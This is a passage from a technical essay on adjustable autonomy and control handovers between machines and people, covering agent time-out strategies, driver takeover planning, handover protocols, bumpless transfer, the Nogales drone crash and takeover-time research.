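| Ask, act after 5 minutes | 7.21 | 3.16 |
| Ask, act after 15 minutes | 5.80 | 5.25 |
| Ask, wait for ever | 5 | 5 |

The five-minute row is Friday's old time-out. It works nearly perfectly when the agent's guess is almost as good as the user's, and poorly when it isn't. Scerri and colleagues explain the real failures the same way. They say a fixed time-out has a high expected utility when the agent's and user's decisions are of similar quality, but a very low one when the user's is ten times better.

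The agent should stop waiting when the expected gain from another minute equals the added penalty for the delay. The expected gain is the chance of an answer in that minute multiplied by the gap in quality between the user's decision and the agent's guess, here 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. After T minutes, the penalty grows by 0.2T per minute, so the agent should wait four minutes. If its guess is worse and the gap is 15, it should wait 15 minutes. If the user is out of the building and takes an hour to answer on average, the agent should wait only 20 seconds with the good guess and 75 seconds with the bad one. She will rarely answer that quickly, so the agent will usually act on its guess even when it is bad.

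If every minute of waiting does the same harm, the two rates never cross, so the agent should either act at once or ask and wait indefinitely. Scerri and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from one of their lemmas. If the harm from waiting does not accelerate and the chance of a response stays constant, an agent that has transferred control should never take it back. Time-outs make sense when each minute of waiting does more harm than the last, or when a person who hasn't answered becomes less likely to answer as time passes.

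Postponing the meeting changes a plan's value more than any choice of time-out. Suppose that a 15-minute postponement subtracts 1 from the value and that waiting before the new start subtracts nothing. For the user who takes five minutes on average, the best plan is to ask, wait one minute, postpone, and then allow her the usual 4 or 15 minutes after the new start. This plan is worth 8.96 if the agent's decision is worth 6, and 8.86 if it is worth −5. The agent's poor judgement makes little difference because the agent will rarely have to decide.

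A second postponement is not always worthwhile. Scerri and colleagues show that for any number K, some combination of penalties and probabilities makes K coordination changes optimal, so no fixed number suits every case. They also find that a postponement has little value when the user is very likely to answer soon or very unlikely to answer at all.

### The second version of Friday

The group implemented these strategies with a Markov decision process, in which the software chooses an action in each state, chance determines the next state, and an algorithm finds the choices with the highest expected total reward. The model of each meeting had 2,800 states, based on factors such as the time, the user's location and the number of earlier delays. The group estimated that a user took five minutes to answer at her workstation, an hour on a handheld computer, and two days to decide whether to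 give a talk.

With these estimates, no single strategy did well in every case. For a small meeting with the user in her office, acting alone scored 14.8 and asking with a time-out scored 41.9. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, both strategies scored 14.6. Waiting indefinitely scored −277 in the first case and about −2 × 10¹⁷ in the second. The last score is so low mainly because the group assumed that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, and it overstates the harm a delayed meeting could realistically do.

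In one experiment, as the researchers raised the penalty for postponing a meeting, Friday asked the user in more states at first and then in fewer. When the penalty is small, Friday can postpone without asking. When it is very large, Friday can confidently decide against postponing. It needs the user's judgement most when the penalty is in between. Raising the penalty for errors in the model therefore doesn't necessarily make a machine consult people more.

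Ten people used the system from June to December 2000, and their assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, and for most of them the assistant made at least half of those delays on its own. According to Scerri and colleagues, none of the earlier catastrophic mistakes happened again, and the remaining errors were mostly requests that came a few minutes too early.

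This is good evidence that the approach can work in daily use, though the users belonged to the group that built it. The group also assigned an infinite cost to postponing the same meeting a fourth time. That limit alone rules out another run of 50 delays, so the expected-utility calculation can't fully explain the good results. Some users also adapted to the machine by coming to meetings a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late.

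Users could also add constraints, such as that Friday must never move a meeting to lunchtime, or must always ask within five minutes of the start. If the constraints forbade every action in some state, the algorithm also forbade that state and any action that might lead to it. This resembles the supervisory control method in the four-state robot example, where one uncontrollable event made the otherwise harmless "start" action unacceptable. In one test, ten constraints pooled from all the users removed 1,180 of 2,760 states.

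Some decisions can be handled with a much simpler method. Friday also ran auctions to choose who would speak at research meetings, and the penalties and response times in these auctions hardly varied. The group replaced the whole decision process with three lines of code for "ask, then act", which closed past auctions within a few hours of when the original process had closed them. By contrast, in randomly generated teams of 3 to 25 decision-makers, the best strategy contained more than one transfer of control in 70 per cent of cases.

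The model treats each decision in isolation, but Scerri and colleagues point out that sending many decisions to the same person makes a prompt answer to any one of them less likely. They also assume that a user who answers is right.

### Planning the transfer into the route

Friday had to deal with each meeting as it came up, but a car that can drive itself only on well-mapped roads can determine from its map, before it sets off, where it will need the driver. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy* (Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues) had already described plans that specify when a machine should request a supervisor's attention and when it should transfer control. *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, 2016) applied this kind of planning to cars.

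In their model, a state consists of a place and the actor in control there, and an action consists of a turning and the actor who should drive next. The transfer may fail. If actor a is driving from s and the plan calls for another actor â, the probability of arriving at s′ with a′ in control is

T_a(s, turning, s′) · ρ(s, a, â, a′).

T_a describes how actor a drives, and ρ is the probability that actor a′ is in charge after an attempt to transfer control to â. The current actor keeps driving during the attempt, and control can move to another actor only if the plan calls for a transfer.

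A state is live if the actor in control can drive there. Wray and colleagues call a policy strong if it guarantees that the system stays in live states, and weak otherwise. A system is strong if its optimal policy is strong. A car approaching an unmapped road with a sleeping driver can't offer this guarantee without a fallback, so Wray and colleagues assume that it can always abort the transfer safely by pulling over.

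The chance that a transfer will fail can then affect the choice of route. Suppose one route takes 20 minutes but has a stretch that needs the driver, and another takes 26 minutes but the car can drive all of it alone. If a failed transfer adds 30 minutes at the roadside, the first route is faster on average only while the chance of failure is below 20 per cent. The car should therefore take the first route when the driver is alert, but switch to the second if drowsiness raises the chance of failure above that level.

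To estimate that chance, the car has to infer the driver's condition from imperfect signs. Wray and colleagues model the transfer as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the software cannot directly observe the true state, so it keeps a probability for each possible state. The states include the time remaining, the last message and the driver's condition. The actions are sending messages to the driver and aborting. Sensors in the car supply noisy observations.

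For example, the car might start with a 50 per cent probability that the driver is attentive. Its camera reports eyes on the road for 90 per cent of attentive drivers and 30 per cent of distracted ones, so a report of eyes on the road raises the probability to 75 per cent. The car then sounds a chime, which 80 per cent of attentive drivers and 20 per cent of distracted ones would answer within a few seconds. If the driver doesn't answer, the probability falls to 43 per cent. The car can then send a more insistent message or prepare to pull over, depending on the time left. The model weighs the benefit of an early message, which leaves time for a second attempt, against the risk of annoying a driver who would have responded anyway.

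In the full version of the paper, Wray and colleagues tested the model with road data from ten cities and reported benefits from collaboration between car and driver. Wray's *Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy* (2019) treats transfer planning as one of three problems in automated driving, and reports simulations and public-road demonstrations for the work as a whole. The guarantee requires that the car can abort safely and that the person can drive on every road. Neither condition holds if the driver is ill and the car is in a tunnel with no hard shoulder.

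### Counting the cost of a switch

A transfer can be a bad idea even if the person would do the job better, because switching has drawbacks of its own. *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025) models this as a cooperative game in which a human and a machine try to minimise a shared cost and either may propose a switch. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, August 2026) develops the model into a framework called Flip-Team.

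Flip-Team compares three options for when the machine is in control. Let g be the future cost the team would save with the human in control, h the cost of the human's takeover action, and a the cost of the machine's request for a transfer. If nothing changes, the team saves nothing. If the human overrides the machine without a request, the override takes effect only with probability p, which the paper calls the human's override propensity, so the expected saving is pg − h. If the machine also requests the transfer, the transfer is certain to succeed and the team saves g − h − a.

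An override without a request beats no change when g is above h/p, and it beats an agreed transfer when g is below a/(1 − p). Both can be true only if

p ≥ h/(h + a).

In the paper's test, h was 0.3 and a was 0.2, which gives a threshold of 0.6. With p at 0.7, an override is the best option for savings between about 0.43 and 0.67. When p is below the threshold, an override is never the best option, but an agreed transfer is still better than leaving the machine in control whenever it saves more than 0.5. A machine with an inattentive supervisor should therefore explicitly ask her to take over rather than count on her to step in. Banik and Hovakimyan likewise advise designers to alert an operator whose propensity is too low.

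Their test simulates a small quadrotor that descends to a target altitude in 30 steps of 0.1 seconds each. A second automatic controller, tuned to act quickly but inefficiently, stands in for the human. The researchers set its propensity by hand to 0.3 at first, 0.7 during most of the descent and 0.4 near the end.

| Rule | Average total cost | Switches | Time under "human" control |
|---|---|---|---|
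| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Always human | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Always autonomous | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human whenever the error exceeds a threshold | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

Flip-Team cost 6 per cent less than constant human control and 11 per cent less than constant autonomy. The paper's conclusion gives these reductions as 35 and 47 per cent, which is inconsistent with its table.

The simple error threshold did worse than never switching. The timing of its switches is a likelier explanation than the unnecessary switches Banik and Hovakimyan suggest, because it switched about half as often as Flip-Team. Under the reported policy, the human also tries to override during the early steps, when her propensity is only 0.3. By the costs above, an agreed transfer would always have had a lower cost.

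No real person took part, and three seconds of flight left little time for one, since a human takeover can itself take seconds. The propensity is also hard to measure. Banik and Hovakimyan propose to estimate it from how often the operator overrides the machine unprompted, but an operator may rarely do so either because she is inattentive or because the machine is flying well.

### Learning where help is needed

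Someone has to supply the probabilities that each of these rules needs. In *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) let the machine learn some of them from the help it receives. Their system has four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a person performs the action; at the second, she approves it beforehand; at the third, she watches and can override it; at the highest, she is absent. In each situation, the system chooses both an action and the level of autonomy for it.

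The choice depends on the total expected loss, including the loss to the person. This is usually lower at a higher level, but not always. If a supervisor has to override a robot at 30 per cent of doors and each override carries a loss of 20, the expected loss from overrides alone is 6 per door. A request for approval with a loss of 4 would be better.

At first, the system has little information about how people will respond at levels it has never used, so it has to experiment. Basich and colleagues restrict this with "gated exploration", in which the system favours neighbouring levels that look more efficient but needs a person's permission before trying a level that is still forbidden. For example, a company might start by letting a robot move freely on empty paths but requiring it to request approval at every road and door.

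Basich and colleagues prove that, under several conditions, such a system ends up at the best level for every action in every situation. The person's responses must be consistent and follow a stable pattern, the system must meet every situation often enough, and it must be able to move from its starting level to the best one through levels the person would permit.

In a simulated campus, a delivery robot requested approval for 45.8 per cent of its actions on its first trip. After 150 trips with the same task, it no longer asked for approval, did 87.5 per cent of its actions unsupervised, and left the rest to a simulated person. This took about 275 responses from that person. With a new random task each time, the robot took about 450 trips and 375 responses to reach nearly the best level of autonomy everywhere.

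A simulated car learned to pass an obstacle by crossing into the oncoming lane. It needed fewer than 60 responses to find the best level in about 90 per cent of states, and it had rarely or never encountered the rest. This is efficient, but a mistaken level would do the most damage in rare states where the car is in the oncoming lane.

The system learns how people treat it, which is only an indirect measure of its skill. Basich and colleagues say that a person who misjudges the system can keep it at a lower level of autonomy than its skill warrants. Giving it too much autonomy is more dangerous. At the supervised level, the system counts the absence of an override as a response, so it cannot distinguish a supervisor who approves from one who is looking at her phone. If the distracted supervisor then grants permission for the top level, the system will operate without supervision because of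 her inattention.

### Calibrated requests for help

A machine can also learn how confident it must be to act without asking a person. KnowNo, a method that researchers at Princeton University and Google DeepMind published in 2023, does this for robots that use a language model to plan. The model proposes several next steps and assigns each a probability. KnowNo keeps every step whose probability is above a cut-off. If exactly one step remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

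This is also an uncertainty threshold, but the designer sets it using conformal prediction, a statistical method with a guarantee. The designer collects n example situations and has people mark the right step in each. Each example's score is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right step, so a high score means the model did badly. For an acceptable error rate ε, the designer sorts the scores from low to high, takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, and calls it q. The robot then keeps every step with a probability of at least 1 − q.

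With 99 examples and an error rate of 10 per cent, q is the 90th lowest score. If q is 0.8, the cut-off is 0.2, and the robot drops any option with a probability below that. Suppose a customer asks the grocery robot to leave her bag at the side door, and the house has two side doors. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, both stay in the set and the robot asks her which one she means. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.10, only the first stays in the set, and the robot goes to that door.

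The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore falls within the first 90 places at least 90 per cent of the time, and whenever it does, the right step is in the set. The robot then either takes the right step or asks a person who can choose it. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo applies the same reasoning to whole sequences of steps.

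The guaranteed 90 per cent is an average over all situations, including those in which the robot asks for help. If the robot acts alone in only a fifth of them, all the permitted errors could occur in that fifth, and half of its unassisted actions could be wrong. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly, and it doesn't account for how long she takes. It no longer applies if the robot learns its cut-off in summer and then works in snow.

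The cut-off also treats a charging bay and a canal alike, although a mistake involving the canal is more dangerous. A designer can calibrate the dangerous decisions separately and allow them an error rate of, say, one in a thousand. She then needs at least 999 labelled examples of such decisions, because with fewer the cut-off would never rule out any options.

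## Carrying out the handover

Once a rule calls for a person to take over, the system still has to pass control to her. A planned handover has six steps: a request, a check that the receiver is ready, a presentation of the system's state, engagement with a confirmation, release by the former controller, and a display of who now has control. A designer can fit these into two seconds or spread them over a minute.

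### From request to display

Suppose the grocery robot has stopped behind a parked van and needs an operator to steer it round. The designer first chooses how early the robot sends its request and how much information the request contains. Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, proposed that a car simulate its planned decisions to find situations it can't handle. They described four kinds of request: a beep at the last moment, an earlier request before the beep, an explanation after the beep, and all three combined.

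An early request gives the operator time to look up, and planning ahead may avoid the handover altogether. But it relies on a forecast, so some early requests will be unnecessary, as when the van drives off before she has opened the right window. An explanation saves her from working out the problem herself, but she has to take it in while also looking at the pavement. Wiehr and colleagues planned a simulator study of the four designs but reported no results.

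Late requests to take over are a common complaint. For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 American drivers of partly automated cars. One said her car often returned control abruptly at roadworks with unclear lane markings, where driving was hardest.

To check readiness, the robot can ask the operator, sense her condition or test her. A "ready" button is simple, but people press such buttons by reflex. Cameras and grip sensors require no effort from her, but they detect only where her eyes and hands are, not whether she understands the scene. For a test, the robot could require her to mark the van on the video before it lets her steer. This takes a few seconds and shows that she is looking at the right robot. A stationary robot can wait for the test, but a moving car usually has to rely on sensors.

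The operator also needs to know what the robot is doing, why it requested help and which commands are still in effect. Designers can easily overlook the commands. If the robot stopped with its wheels turned hard left, an operator who presses "forward" expecting it to go straight will send it into the road. A full set of readings is suitable when the transfer is slow, but an urgent transfer calls for a short summary.

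Engagement can take one action or two, and the designer has to decide who may complete it. The rules of the Iranian Classification Society, which sets technical standards for ships, allow control of the engines to pass between the bridge and the machinery spaces only through an action in the main machinery space or its control station. The bridge crew therefore can't take control on their own, which is sensible if an engineer might be working on an engine. For the robot, one click by the operator is probably enough, as long as the confirmation names what she now controls, such as "steering and speed".

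The robot's software could release these control points as soon as it sends the request, or only after the operator has engaged. Early release is simpler, and it may be unavoidable if the software has failed. If the software still works, though, early release leaves the robot without a controller until the operator engages. Late release relies for a few more seconds on software that has just requested a handover, but even software that is performing poorly can usually hold a robot still.

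Finally, everyone who might believe they have control should be able to see who has it. The Iranian rules require an indicator at each location from which someone can control the engines. A permanent indicator works well with a sound, because people may miss the moment when the indicator changes, and the sound marks that moment but doesn't last. The indicator should take its information from the robot, because a button that turns green when the operator presses it shows only that she pressed it.

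### One holder at a time

Whatever choices the designer makes, three rules should always hold:

1. Each control point has exactly one holder, unless the designer intends two controllers to share it.
2. The former controller releases a control point only after the new one has confirmed engagement.
3. Every request ends in engagement or in a safe state within a set time.

The first two rules seem to conflict. If the software releases control before the operator takes it, nobody controls the robot in between, and a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 75 centimetres in half a second. If she takes control before the software releases it, both can send steering commands, and the robot may alternate between them.

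The solution is to make the transfer atomic, which means that it happens completely or not at all. The robot keeps a single record of who controls its steering, and it obeys only the controller named there. Once the operator confirms that she is ready to engage, the robot replaces "software" with "operator 7" in one operation.

Ships had a mechanical way to transfer control long before they had software. Handles at several places on a ship can send speed orders to an indicator in the engine room. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires that moving any one handle connect it to the indicator and disconnect all the others at the same time. The pointers showing the engine room's reply must move together at every location, so people at the disconnected handles can see the reply too.

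The robot should transfer related control points together or not at all. If the operator receives steering but the software keeps control of speed, she may be steering around the van while the software accelerates towards what it still classifies as a clear path.

Commands sent over a radio link can arrive late. If an operator sends "turn left" just before handing the robot to a colleague, the command may arrive after the transfer. To avoid obeying it, the robot can number its transfers and require every command to carry the current number. After transfer 42, it ignores any command marked 41.

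The second complication is that confirmations can get lost. Suppose the robot records operator 7 as the holder, but the message telling her so never arrives. She then holds control of the robot without knowing it. She could acknowledge each confirmation, but the acknowledgement can get lost too, and then the robot can't determine whether she received the confirmation. No fixed number of messages over an unreliable link can remove this uncertainty for both sides.

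The third rule limits the damage by making the robot stop if it receives no valid command from the new holder within, say, two seconds. The time limit must also leave the robot enough time to stop. For example, a robot that will reach the road in 20 seconds and needs two seconds to stop must begin stopping within 18 seconds if its request goes unanswered.

### Emergency overrides

A planned handover depends on the current controller's cooperation, but in an emergency that controller may have failed. An override therefore skips the request and the readiness check, and takes effect without waiting for a release. Under a US shipping rule reproduced by FindLaw, the manual backup positions for controlling a ship's propulsion must be able to override all remote and automatic positions and work independently of them. This lets an engineer at a backup position take control even if the bridge computer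 doesn't release it.

After an override, each control point must still have one holder. Once a person overrides the robot's software, the software must not take the control points back by itself, even if it calculates that the danger has passed. The system should display the new holder immediately, because nobody else was expecting the change.

An override skips the presentation of the system's state, so it should normally cover only actions that need little knowledge of that state. For example, a passer-by can use the robot's stop button but not its steering. An aircraft has no equivalent of stopping, so an override may have to give the pilot full control, which makes the missing information matter much more.

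### Matching the commands

A transfer can satisfy all three rules and still jolt the machine. Control engineers call a transfer "bumpless" if the command to the machine doesn't jump when the controller changes.

A common type of automatic controller adds two terms to calculate its command u:

u = K·e + I.

Here e is the current error, the gap between the desired and measured values, and K is a fixed gain. The product K·e is the proportional term. The integral term, I, accumulates past errors and supplies the steady part of the command.

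Imagine a person heating a tank by hand, with the steam valve 40 per cent open. The tank is 5 degrees too cold, and the automatic controller's gain is 2 percentage points per degree, so its proportional term is 10 per cent. To leave the valve where it is, the integral term must start at

I₀ = 40 − 10 = 30 per cent.

If the controller's integral term starts at zero, its first command is 10 per cent, and the valve drops from 40 per cent to 10 just as the person lets go. The integral term then has to make up the missing 30 points. If it grows by 0.1 points per second for each degree of error, an initial error of 5 degrees adds half a point per second, and recovery at that rate would take a minute. Meanwhile the tank cools, which increases the error and makes the integral term grow faster, so the tank may later overheat.

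Letting the controller run in the background before the switch can cause the opposite problem. Its integral term keeps growing even though its output has no effect on the valve. After two minutes at half a point per second, the term reaches 60 per cent, so the first command is 70 per cent and the valve jumps up by 30 points. To prevent this, the waiting controller usually keeps recalculating I₀ from the valve's actual position, so that it can take over smoothly at any moment.

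Transfers to a person are harder to match, because software can change a number in its memory but a lever stays where somebody left it. Suppose the controller has the valve at 55 per cent and the hand lever is at 40. The system could:

- refuse the transfer until the person has moved the lever to 55, which is simple but slow;
- move the lever with a motor, which adds cost and another part that can fail;
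- ignore the lever until it passes through 55, which is cheap but leaves the person briefly pushing a lever that does nothing;
- treat lever movements as changes from the present value, in which case the lever's position no longer shows the valve's position.

The Iranian ship rules require a means of preventing the thrust from changing when control moves from one location to another.

Matching preserves the old command even if it was a bad one, so an emergency stop should replace that command rather than match it.

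### The crash near Nogales

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone on a night patrol for US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after its pilot switched control from one console to another. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, explained the design problem to the agency in its letter *Safety Recommendation* (2007).

The ground station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot flew the aircraft from one, and a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the other. Each console had a "condition lever". On the console that controlled the aircraft, the forward position opened the engine's fuel valve and the middle position closed it. On the camera console, the same lever adjusted the camera's iris, and the middle position, where people usually left it, locked the setting.

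The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) reports that the pilot's console froze early that morning. A checklist called for him to match the levers on the second console to those on the first, and to have pilots in both seats, ready to switch back. He told investigators that he was in a hurry and did not use the checklist. The Border Patrol agent had left his seat, and nobody replaced him.

Control moved to the second console at 03:32:57. Its lever was in the middle position, which cut off the fuel, and four seconds later an engine-out warning appeared on one of the displays. The second console's main display did not show engine data, since a camera operator doesn't need it. The display with the warning was crowded with other warnings, and the station used the same tone for every fault. A technician heard the tone and thought it meant a lost satellite connection.

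The pilot saw the aircraft losing height but didn't know why, and he wrongly thought the second console had frozen too. The crew therefore shut down the radio link so that the aircraft would follow the route programmed for a lost connection. With its engine stopped, it sank out of radio range instead. It hit the ground at about 03:50, within 100 yards of a house, and injured nobody. According to the NTSB, the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly.

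The second console took control as designed, and the aircraft responded to it. But at the switch, the system applied whatever position the second console's lever was in, which changed the fuel command from "open" to "closed". The same pilot was the controller before and after, so this wasn't a transfer of control by the ISO/IEC definition, but a change of console needs the same care as a change of controller.

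The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of the flight instructor whose presence the agency required. It also listed repeated, unresolved console failures as a factor. A log showed 16 lockups in less than five months. The pilot had only 27 hours on the Predator B. He had 519 on an earlier model, the Predator A, whose console has no condition lever to match. His training records showed no specific instruction in switching consoles.

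The design was arguably more to blame than the official cause suggests. In July 2004, the engine of a very similar Coast Guard drone had shut down after a switch between operating positions, although that crew restarted it. The checklist was the only protection against a known hazard, and a pilot with a frozen screen is likely to skip a checklist.

One proposal after the Nogales crash was to block transfers between the consoles when their levers are in different positions. The NTSB had not received enough detail to judge whether this worked. A block would have prevented this crash, but it could cause another if it depends on readings from a console that has frozen. A safer version would compare the lever position on the console taking control with the last fuel command the aircraft accepted, or keep the valve open until the pilot has deliberately moved that lever.

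### Switching at once or gradually

A driver who takes the wheel may not be ready for the next bend, even when the commands are matched. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) describes the first seconds after a handover as a period of higher risk, when the driver's mental state is changing quickly. The automation keeps some influence during those seconds in a gradual transfer.

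The simplest way to do this is to blend the two commands. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, give the formula as

u = λu_h + (1 − λ)u_c,

where u_h is the human's command, u_c is the computer's and λ is the human's share, from 0 to 1. In an abrupt switch, λ jumps from 0 to 1. In a gradual one, it might rise evenly over four seconds. If the driver turns the wheel 20 degrees after one second while the automation holds it straight, the car then steers by only 5 degrees. This is helpful if she jerked the wheel in surprise, but dangerous if she was avoiding a child.

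Blending the two commands can also be worse than following either one alone. If the driver steers 10 degrees left to avoid a fallen box and the automation steers 10 degrees right, giving them equal weight sends the car straight into the box.

Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways of combining the commands. In haptic shared control, the driver and a motor both apply force to the same steering wheel, so she can feel the automation's steering commands. In input mixing, software combines her steering with the automation's output before it reaches the road wheels, so she may not feel when the two differ. Both designs rely on the first rule's exception for intended sharing, so they need an order of priority, as overlapping spans of control do. One option is to limit the motor's force so that the driver can easily overcome it.

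*Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of gradually handing steering back to the driver in a real car. Twenty-six people took over the steering on a closed test area at 36 km/h, once while keeping to a lane and once while changing lanes. In one method, the automation's steering force faded at a fixed rate whatever the driver did. In the other, a motor guided the driver's hands while the driver's measured control was poor, and made only small corrections once it had improved.

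| Task | Fixed fade | Adaptive guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to a lane | 8.0 s | 4.4 s |
| Changing lanes | 7.9 s | 4.4 s |

These are average times from the takeover request until the steering first became steady. Adaptive guidance cut both by about 45 per cent. The paper gives 51 per cent for the first task, but that does not match its own averages. Steering was also more consistent with adaptive guidance.

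The result favours guidance that adapts to the driver over a fixed fade, but part of the measured gain may come from the motor steadying the steering rather than from the driver recovering faster. The experiment included no emergencies and no abrupt switch. For evidence on abrupt switching, Lv and colleagues cite earlier simulator-style tests with human drivers, in which shared control did better than shutting the automation off immediately.

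Shared control seems to be harder in urgent situations. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021), in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, tested a shared takeover with 32 drivers in a simulator and found that it improved safety overall. When another vehicle braked suddenly, however, the shared takeover widened the differences between drivers, mainly because some found it mentally demanding. Zhou and colleagues suggest training for this reason.

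*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared haptic shared control with traded control, an all-or-nothing design. In their simulator, 24 people overtook slower traffic on a two-way road while the car controlled its own speed. In each of the eight automated drives, four with each design, the automation steered towards a motorcycle without warning, and the driver had to prevent the collision.

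Under traded control, the automation gave up the steering when the driver's turning force passed 0.2 newton metres, and began to take it back once her force had stayed below that level for more than a second. The second rule is risky because a driver who has just avoided a motorcycle and is now holding the wheel still on a straight road applies very little force. The automation may then take back the steering even though she never agreed to give it up.

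The more drivers' steering force conflicted with the automation's, the less they felt that the car understood their intentions. Drivers also said that resistance to their steering reduced their sense of control, while subtle guidance in the direction they wanted increased it. George and colleagues treat these findings as preliminary because the participants were all aged 23 to 36 and came from one university's community. The researchers also left out takeover requests and warning sounds, so their experiment compares ways of correcting a car, not complete handovers.

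### Takeovers nobody intended

A threshold of 0.2 newton metres is very low. On a steering wheel with a radius of 20 centimetres, it corresponds to a force of one newton at the rim, roughly the weight of a small apple. A driver can exceed it by accident, for example when she takes a hand off the wheel to scratch her nose.

Some drivers on public roads take back control by accident. One driver Perry and Ammari interviewed said that most of his transitions were accidental. He would tap the brake by reflex when entering a corner, which switched the system off. His car also required steady pressure on the wheel as proof that he was there, but if he flinched and gripped harder, it gave him the steering. He took to resting his elbow on the armrest to keep the pressure constant. Another driver said that barely touching the brake pedal disengaged the system.

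Perry and Ammari attribute these accidents to a mismatch between a system that is either on or off and driving habits that vary continuously. The interviews covered only 16 drivers, 12 of them in Teslas, so they can't show how common such accidents are, but they do show that people with at least six months' experience of their cars still have them.

In the first driver's account, pressure on the wheel was used for two of the six steps. Light pressure confirmed that the driver was ready, and slightly more pressure gave the driver control. A camera or a touch-sensitive rim could check readiness instead, so that only turning the wheel would count as a takeover.

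The brake tap is a different problem, since the driver wanted to slow down but not to steer. He used one control point, and the automation handed him all of them. This also breaks the second rule, because the automation releases the steering without confirming that he has taken it. He noticed, but a driver who brushes the pedal and then looks away could leave the car with nobody steering.

Raising the threshold would prevent some of these accidents, but it would also make the car resist drivers who want control, which participants in George and colleagues' study disliked. Making the system wait to see whether a touch is deliberate would also delay these drivers. During a 0.3-second wait, a car at 108 km/h travels nine metres.

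According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, each control position for a ship's propulsion must have a manual emergency stop with a guard. A guard such as a cover makes the stop harder to trigger by accident, but lifting it takes a moment. That delay is acceptable on a ship but would not be for a car's brake pedal.

A car could instead respond in proportion to how hard the driver brakes or steers. A light tap on the brake would slow the car at once but leave the automation steering until the driver had both hands on the wheel, while a hard press or a firm turn would give her full control immediately. The display would have to show steering and speed separately, because after a light tap the driver would control the speed while the car still steered.

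## Measuring what a transfer costs the person taking over

A driver can take full control of an automated car at once by turning the wheel firmly, but she may not drive well for another half a minute. Any rule for when to transfer control needs an estimate of this drop in performance. Flip-Team assumes a cost of 0.3 for a human takeover. Psychologists have tried to measure the drop, mostly by having simulated automated cars give up control and recording what the driver does next.

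### Four kinds of cost

ISO/IEC defines the cost of control as the resources someone spends controlling an AI system, including time, space, energy and materials, together with the external effects. These include side effects, such as a change to the surroundings. If an operator reverses a grocery robot off a kerb, she uses her time and some of the robot's battery, and she may flatten a flower bed. ISO/IEC warns that some side effects are irreversible, and that undoing or retrying a failed change of state can take extra time and power.

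TS 8200 has separate headings for the cost of control and the cost of transferring it. A transfer can take an operator's time even if she never applies control. For example, if she engages control of a robot stuck behind a van and the van drives off before she touches the steering, the transfer may still have taken 20 seconds of her shift.

For the person taking over, the cost has four main parts:

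| Cost | What she loses | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The seconds before her first useful action | Time from the request to the first steering or braking |
| Attention | Her view of everything except the machine that called her | Where she looks, and for how long |
| Degraded performance | The quality of her control just after the takeover | Lane position, steering corrections, harshness of braking |
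| Interruption | Progress on whatever she was doing before | Time until she is working normally on it again |

The effects of a transfer that matter most depend on the machine. A stationary robot can wait, so taking over mainly takes the operator's time and interrupts their other work. In a moving car, poor driving after a transfer can kill someone. A person who takes over a software agent's half-finished task must also find out what the agent has already done.

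### How quickly people react

Most experiments measure takeover time, which runs from the request, or from the event that calls for a takeover, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These studies reported 520 mean takeover times, one for each group and condition, which averaged 2.72 seconds.

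The means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which the car counted down from 60 seconds. To find out what causes such differences, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study:

| Change | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
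| Traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| A visual task with free hands | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| A takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| A second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| A sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

The effects marked with an asterisk come from five or fewer studies each.

They also built a statistical model of all 520 means. For an urgent takeover with an audible request, a visual task, free hands and no nearby traffic, the predicted mean is 2.15 seconds. A handheld device raises it to 2.71 seconds, and nearby traffic raises it to 2.58. The effects multiply in this model, so a driver with both would take about 3.25 seconds on average.

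A longer time budget makes all these numbers harder to interpret. Drivers with more time use some of it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so takeover time partly depends on how urgent they think the takeover is. A company that tests its car with a 30-second budget will record slow takeovers, even if the same drivers could respond in three seconds. With a five-second budget it will record fast ones, but some drivers may brake or swerve dangerously. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise against treating a low takeover time as a goal in itself.

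Motivation may also explain why age had no consistent effect, even in studies that compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older people generally have slower reactions, but they may drive more cautiously and take over promptly when they could have waited.

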